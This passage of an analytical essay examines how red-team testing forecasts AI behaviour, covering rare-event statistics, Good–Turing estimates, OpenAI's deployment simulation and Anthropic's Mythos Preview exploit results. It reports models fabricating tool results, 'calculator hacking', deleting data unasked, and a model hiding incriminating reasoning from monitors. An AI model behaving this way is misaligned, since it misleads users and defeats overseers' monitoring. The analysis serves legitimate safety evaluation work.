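Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because common faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. When one command and control system was tested, Littlewood and Strigini report, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce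 a new fault, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence from the previous version. The same is true when a developer retrains a model after testing it.

Most of an observer's confidence that software is very reliable therefore has to come from something other than testing. In other kinds of engineering, it can come from a well-understood theory or from making only small changes to a proven design. Littlewood and Strigini found that software offered less of this support, and language models seem to offer even less, since developers can't predict a model's abilities from its design.

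One response is to avoid needing such confidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Plants that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. A similar approach seems sensible for AI developers, who could choose safeguards that would still work if a model were more capable than it appeared in tests.

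### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike. But a query that draws out a dangerous answer once in 200 tries is much closer to working than one that does so once in a billion, even if the model refuses both the first time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict what a model will do over many more queries than its testers ran. Unlike scaling forecasts, which are about larger models, these predictions are about heavier use of the same model.

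Jones and colleagues begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it will show the behaviour. Testers can estimate this by sampling many answers or, if they are interested in one exact answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers study the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. This is roughly the highest elicitation probability in a batch of n queries.

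They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. It is about −1.9 when p is 0.001, 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a straight line:

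log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Because log(1/n) is −log n, this rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The last formula in the paper has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it. The score Q converts back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

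For example, suppose that 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 0.001 and 0.1% have one above 0.01. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −15.6, and it continues as follows:

| Share of queries above the threshold | Threshold | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
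| 0.001% (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

A developer could get the first two rows from about 1,000 queries, the best of which works roughly once in 100 tries. The last row predicts that the best of 100,000 queries will work about once in eight tries. Multiplying the threshold by ten in each row would give a probability of 1, and the formula with the misprinted sign would give 0.99.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safer than it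 is. The method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least a few thousand on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. Those forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best query would work more than half the time.

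A developer also has to consider the combined risk from queries that are each unlikely to draw out the behaviour. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing it out, the probability that it appears at least once is above 99%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even though no single query worked reliably.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their queries after seeing how the model responds, and that people may start using a model in new ways. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, and a popular model can receive billions a day.

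Unexpected capabilities are also harder to assess this way, because testers must name the behaviour and have a way to detect it before they can measure near misses. The experiments on dangerous substances mostly measured how often a model gave out information it normally refused to give, which is a propensity rather than a capability. The method might work for estimating a model's chance of solving a hard task under different prompts, but these experiments didn't test that. It would probably do badly on a password-locked model, whose answers without the password may contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

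### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many of its animals belong to species they haven't yet seen. A standard solution is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the species that turned up exactly once:

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/n,

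where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of observations.

To see why this works, suppose a kind appears in each observation with probability p. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n observations is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so on average it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to f₁/n. The chance that it is absent from n observations and appears in the next is p(1 − p)^n. For a rare kind these two quantities are almost equal, and so are their sums over all kinds.

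Suppose a red team runs 1,000 sessions and sees 40 kinds of unexpected ability, 12 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This estimate doesn't determine how many kinds remain unseen, because 12 kinds that each appear once in 1,000 sessions would give the same chance as 1,200 that each appear once in 100,000.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimator to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. The "species" can be any property of a test run, such as the path taken through the code, so the estimator is useful even when the fuzzer has found no faults. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error. A red team could use a similar approach by sorting all the behaviors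 it observes in a model, including harmless ones, into kinds and counting the kinds it saw only once.

Böhme tried the approach on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found it reasonably accurate. But the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, a team that tests a model only in a chat window can't use the estimator to learn about abilities that depend on tools.

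The method also assumes that the chance of meeting each kind stays the same during the search. Many fuzzers break this assumption by concentrating on inputs similar to those that worked before. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer had run 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes. A related formula, also based on counts of rare finds, predicted that it would reach 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive search. He also found that this bias shrank the longer the fuzzer ran.

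Red teams adapt even more, which can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose a team makes 100 varied attempts and finds ten abilities once each, which gives an estimate of 10%. If it then spends 900 attempts repeating a trick it already knows, the estimate falls to 1%, although the team has learned nothing about what remains. If the team instead lists each discovery only once, as written reports often do, every ability on the list appears exactly once and the estimate is 100%.

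Users may also encounter different problems than testers do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's sample reflects how the fuzzer generates inputs rather than how people use the software, so they recommend counting what beta users encounter. They call f₁/n a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 user reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk only 53% of the time.

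*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee under which 10,000 independent samples place the true figure within about five percentage points of the Good–Turing estimate, with 95% confidence. That margin is far too wide for a behaviour that would matter at a rate of one in 100,000. If testers have found no failures of any kind in those samples, the rule of three gives a much tighter upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. This bound includes failures that nobody has named, as long as the testers would recognise them. Good–Turing is more useful once testers have found some failures.

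The closest application to advanced AI is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026). Testers are often tempted to keep checking the estimate and stop as soon as it looks low enough, but doing so makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable. Li and colleagues replace it with a bound that stays valid whenever testers stop.

The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit u. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

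1 + λ(u − Z),

where Z is 1 if the session showed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u = 0.1 and λ = 1, each session without a new failure adds 10% and each new failure wipes out 90%. If the chance of a new failure is really above the limit, the gambler loses money on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by 20. Reaching that level is therefore good evidence that the chance is below the limit. It takes 32 sessions in a row without a new failure, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires. The full method spreads the money over many sizes of bet and many starting times, because testers usually find several new failures early on.

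Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people used AI agents to write code. A language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, so even in ordinary use, a lot was still undiscovered after several thousand sessions.

The method can account for differences between testing and real use if testers know how much more often they try each task than users do. They might know this for broad categories of work, but they are unlikely to know it for a newly invented attack. The failures that worry people most about dangerous capabilities are extremely rare and have no upper limit on the harm they could do. Li and colleagues state that sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm from such failures.

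### Comparing what two teams find

A developer can also estimate what remains by having two teams search separately and comparing their discoveries. Suppose that the first team finds 20 capabilities, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If the second team's discoveries are a fair sample of everything there is to find, the first team found about two-thirds of the total, so

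total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Between them the teams found 25, which leaves about five still to be found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between the faults that different inspectors found.

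The result depends on the teams being independent, and teams often miss the same things. Suppose the scope of the tests above also included 50 chemical capabilities, and neither team had a chemist. The lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 80. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software. Programs that separate teams write to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Similarly, both red teams are likely to find the capabilities that are easy to elicit and miss the harder ones.

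Red teamers also tend to look in the same places. *STAR* (2024) notes that those free to explore may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses and produce clusters of similar attacks. This increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. Automated red teamers trained on similar text could have the same effect.

Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, they might have only two discoveries in common, and the formula would give a total of 150. The estimate also rises, from 30 to 60, if the teams describe five of their ten shared discoveries so differently that nobody matches them. Matching capabilities across reports would be difficult, given how often reviewers disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

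No one seems to have published a case of using Good–Turing or the overlap method on an AI red team's findings. Good–Turing does have some related uses besides the work on coding agents. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to estimate what share of the situations a machine-learning system will face have too little support in its data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of it to estimate how much knowledge of a given kind, such as theorems, a language model has but has not yet expressed. This is close to counting latent capabilities, but the researchers chose the kind of knowledge in advance and were not looking for dangerous skills.

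The overlap method would be easy to try, because Lu and colleagues' two searches of GPT-4o, which used different models to propose the tasks, produced the sort of data it needs. An estimate from them would probably be too low, for the reasons above, but a developer could at least conclude from a small overlap that much remained to be found. A large overlap would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the search was nearly complete or that both searchers tended to miss the same things.

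Readers can better judge what to conclude from a red team's report if they know what the team left out. Feffer and Sinha recommend that testers name in their reports the significant areas of risk they knowingly did not probe. If testers report that neither team had a chemist, readers will know that an estimate of 30 capabilities does not cover chemistry.

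## Forecasts from testing compared with behaviour after release

A red team's report is partly a prediction. Testers expect users to run into harmful behaviour that the model showed readily in testing, and they expect trouble to be rare if they found none. After release, the developer can check these predictions against its records of what the model did, but few developers have published such a check. In the most detailed one, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave and then counted how often they did. They were testing their own method, not red teaming, but they also checked how well a more traditional set of adversarial prompts predicted the same outcomes.

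### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
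5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Real conversations include uses that no test writer would think of, and a random sample contains each use about as often as it occurs. If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. A test made of deliberately hard prompts can't give such a rate. Models also rarely recognise these conversations as tests, as the GPT-5.2 experiment on evaluation awareness showed. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation because longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

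Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, third-party software built on the models, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

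They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

One rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in deciding whether to launch a model, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. The other forecast assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

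Williams and colleagues made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts could not have been fitted to the results, but they did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released.

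### Whether a misbehaviour would rise or fall

A developer may mostly want to know which problems are about to get worse. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

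The 92% for simulation represents 12 of 13 cases, and the 54% for Challenging Prompts represents 7, pooled over three releases. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Simulation was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, not predictions in the wrong direction. All three concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models and so could not indicate a rise or a fall. This is a real weakness, since the rate of extremist content in actual use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

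Simulation is probably better at predicting the direction of a change. It was right about all five large changes on which the two methods differed, but five cases are too few to say how much better it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* attributes the 54% to "standard tests", but Williams and colleagues compared simulation with only one set of prompts about disallowed content.

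### How close the forecast rates were

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to very poor. These are some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
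| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False claims about tools roughly tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, making it far more accurate than assuming an unchanged rate. For calculator hacking, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

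OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the research, gives the typical error over all the releases as a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, calculations from the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. Both have a typical error of about a factor of 1.5, but the worst error is a factor of about five for the old rates and 21 for the simulation.

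The formal test gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the misbehaviour appears in K of N replies,

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. On average over the 20 categories, simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). In other words, if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to simulation would turn up about two times in three. Simulation did have the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It is most useful when something has changed, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates those will be.

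Simulation did better than Challenging Prompts on average (p = 0.047) and in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before release did not significantly beat either rival (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). This is the study's least favourable result for using the method to decide on a release, because only those forecasts existed at the time.

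The overall score also depends mostly on a few common misbehaviours, and a single number for one of them changed the outcome. The researchers had first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. After they corrected this and the other mistake, simulation went from slightly better than that assumption to slightly worse. Rare misbehaviours have little effect on the score. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of about 3.5, yet that category affected the comparison only about a fortieth as much as calculator hacking did. A red team looking for rare and severe harms would want a score that gives them more weight.

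### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people start using the new model differently or because the simulation does not match the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations people later had with it. Any gap between the simulated replies and the real ones must come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors were of this kind. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

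They suspect the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses to produce replies, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, the forecasts should improve a good deal. But in the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its products after launch. A forecast made from the previous months' conversations can't anticipate this variation.

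Tools make realistic simulation harder. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They then gave a judging model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and had it pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulating model could consult the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. But a simulation that looks real to a judge may still give wrong responses when the new model does something that the old one never did.

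### Calculator hacking

The most relevant result for finding unexpected behaviour concerns calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. Their automated audit found it in the replies from a simulated release of GPT-5.1.

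OpenAI argues in its post that realistic contexts can bring out a behaviour that is absent from the conversations used to start the simulation. That seems right. Nobody needed to write a test for calculator hacking, because people were already asking the kind of question that provoked it. A fixed list of harms would have missed this sort of discovery.

The discovery of calculator hacking is a single case, and the researchers made it after they knew what there was to find. Even a method that catches only 5% of new misbehaviours could have caught this one. Calculator hacking was also unusually easy to find, because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied. Williams and colleagues call the discovery limited evidence about the method's sensitivity. The simulation also did not measure the behaviour accurately, with a 21-fold error for GPT-5.4.

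For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. The threshold comes from a calculation like the one behind the rule of three. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, which makes the chance of missing any at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, which a sceptic could question.

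OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents inside the company and rates its severity from 0 to 4. To simulate an unknown kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI deleted the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again on cases rated 3. The monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so more than half of the unfamiliar cases would probably have gone unread. OpenAI was adding stages to flag lower-rated cases that looked unusual.

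### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI kept using simulation, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer could improve its simulation and still test earlier forecasts by keeping the old version running until it has scored them.

The same card reports one success. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI's staff used the model, monitoring showed a rise of similar size. The card gives no figure for either rise. The result was also only partly a forecast, because some of the conversations used to start the simulation came from staff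 who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the next flagship model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitors missing more misbehaviour. Comparing the forecast with later monitoring would not settle this, because the same limitation would affect both.

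Adversarial testing and real use have also produced different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement from August, reports tests of an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who were deliberately difficult. The updated model broke OpenAI's rules in 9.9% of its replies about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies. The test may have exposed a weakness that rarely appears in ordinary conversations, or it may have been a false alarm. OpenAI planned to investigate the difference.

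### What the comparison leaves out

Challenging Prompts is a poor substitute for a human red team because it is a fixed set of requests that earlier models failed on, and nobody adapts them to what the new model does. People who can follow up an odd reply might do much better than 54%, or worse, because they would be looking for severe failures rather than estimating how common each one is. The study didn't test this. It also has no comparison with adversarial prompts for the nine kinds of dishonesty and related behaviour, which include calculator hacking.

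All 20 outcomes are propensities, not capabilities. The audit for new behaviour also looked only for misalignment, so it would not have counted an unexpected capability that involved no misalignment as a discovery.

Old conversations are also a poor test of new abilities. People tend to ask for what they think a model can do, and they stop asking for things it keeps failing at. If a new model could find a kind of software flaw that its predecessor could not, few conversations with the predecessor would give it the chance. A new tool would not appear in those conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how the method would cope with a sudden change in what a model can do, and that is the case that matters most for emergent capabilities.

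OpenAI's post mentions that simulation could estimate any property of a model in use. A developer might therefore find new capabilities by replaying requests at which the old model failed and looking for the ones at which the new model succeeds. This would find only abilities that somebody had already asked for, and it would need graders that can recognise success at a task no earlier model had managed. Still, it would be easy to try on conversations that the developer already has.

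OpenAI does not expect its simulation method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it describes simulation as a complement to red teaming rather than a replacement.

### How little other evidence there is

OpenAI staff ran every comparison described so far, using private data and OpenAI's own graders. Outsiders could run a weaker version. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of these conversations, they correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would do better on a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. This is accurate enough to detect a large change, though the WildChat conversations are old and include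 little tool use.

There seems to be no other published study from 2025 or 2026, by developers or independent researchers, that scores a red team's findings against later incidents. Most of the discussion is about why such findings might not carry over to real-world use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study that bears on benchmarks rather than red teaming, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

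Criticism of red teaming is mostly argument rather than measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites Friedler and colleagues, who concluded from a large public red teaming event in 2023 that the practice cannot effectively assess AI's harms to society. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that such critiques, including *Comparison requires valid measurement*, do not quantify the gap or show where more data would close it. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to people who trust red teaming, since they do not have the figures either.

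The way companies organise red teaming is one obstacle to comparing its forecasts with behaviour after release. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with practitioners, found that red teaming often happens after a product is finished, just before release, which makes it difficult to carry the findings into later evaluations. To make the comparison, someone would need to keep the red team's predictions in a form that others can check, and look for the same behaviours months later.

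*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how regulators require staged testing before people can use a drug, and then collect reports of harm once it is on sale. Regulators can use these reports to restrict the drug or add warnings for patients at particular risk. AI developers already monitor their models after release, so much of the data needed to compare forecasts from testing with later behaviour probably exists.

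## Capabilities found in time, found late and overestimated

There are few systematic comparisons between testing and later use, so much of the evidence on unexpected capabilities comes from individual cases. Developers have published unusually full accounts of three from 2025 and 2026: a hacking ability that Anthropic found before general release, a change in ChatGPT's behaviour that OpenAI's testers partly noticed, and an attack that OpenAI's models carried out during a test. The fourth is a biology trial in which AI helped people less than earlier tests had suggested. Each case shows which of the four conditions for a discovery (scope, elicitation, sampling and recognition) held and which failed.

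### Claude Mythos Preview and software exploits

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, in a project with Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Only two of several hundred attempts worked, and only in a test set-up without some of Firefox's usual defences. Anthropic concluded that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

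On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with it. The new model produced a working exploit 181 times and got partial control of the target another 29 times. The researchers don't report the total number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from these counts.

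Many of the 181 exploits probably relied on the same few flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Mythos Preview, describes a formal version of the exercise with 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it exploited four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The formal version gives half marks for partial control, so its percentages measure something different from the counts of 2 and 181.

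Another earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on the version of the task without the two flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two flaws as promising, failed to exploit them, and so spent less effort on flaws it could have used. A tester who had only the first version of the task would have underestimated Sonnet 4.6.

The apparent size of the improvement depends on how hard the test is, which recalls the dispute over metrics and emergence. Carlini and colleagues also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later added results from two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

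| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: score for reproducing known flaws | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Open-source programs: crashes of the two mildest grades | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits of the intended flaw, in 898 tasks | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

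A developer who looked only at CyberGym would have seen steady progress. Mythos Preview solved every task in every attempt on Cybench, another older benchmark, which mainly shows that Cybench had become too easy. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for the model when they first examined the model, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only in the following weeks.

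Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the model real software and asked it to look for flaws that nobody had reported. This also ruled out that the model was remembering answers from its training data. Any single run was likely to fail. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

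All four conditions held. Hacking was already in scope, and the exercise from the previous model could be reused. The researchers elicited the ability with a simple set-up that let the model run programs and check its own work, and they sampled the model many times. The ability was also easy to recognise, because an exploit either obtains a protected file or doesn't. Few dangerous abilities are this easy to check. Even within computer security, Carlini and colleagues had no comparably reliable check for logic flaws, where a program runs as coded but not as its designers intended.

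### How much of a surprise it was

In its March post, Anthropic predicted that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. That forecast may have drawn on inside knowledge, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

The speed of the change was less expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a single index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was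 about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The ability therefore only partly meets the definition of an emergent capability. Opus 4.6 had already written two exploits, so testers knew what kind of ability to look for, but they did not expect it to become so strong so soon.

Outside tests by AISI support this. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second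 simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates the computers that run industrial equipment.

That negative result was out of date by May, when a newer version of the same model that AISI had received finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since no model had completed that simulation before. Neither simulation has active defenders, and AISI does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended network.

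It is harder to establish whether the ability emerged without anyone aiming for it. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have it, and attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic could plausibly have trained the model on hacking or related work, although this is an inference and not based on inside knowledge. Hacking suits reinforcement learning very well, because a program can check whether an attack worked and there is a vast supply of software to practise on. Anthropic also already had hacking tests that it could have adapted for training. The word "explicitly" leaves room for training on related tasks, such as reproducing and fixing security flaws. Epoch AI's review measures the size of the improvement but can't establish its cause. Anthropic's tests discovered the ability if it had not trained the model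 to hack, and otherwise confirmed a result it had worked towards. In either case, Anthropic measured the ability before deciding whom to give the model to.

### What happened after the announcement

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and gave it first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws. Epoch AI found that the total number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

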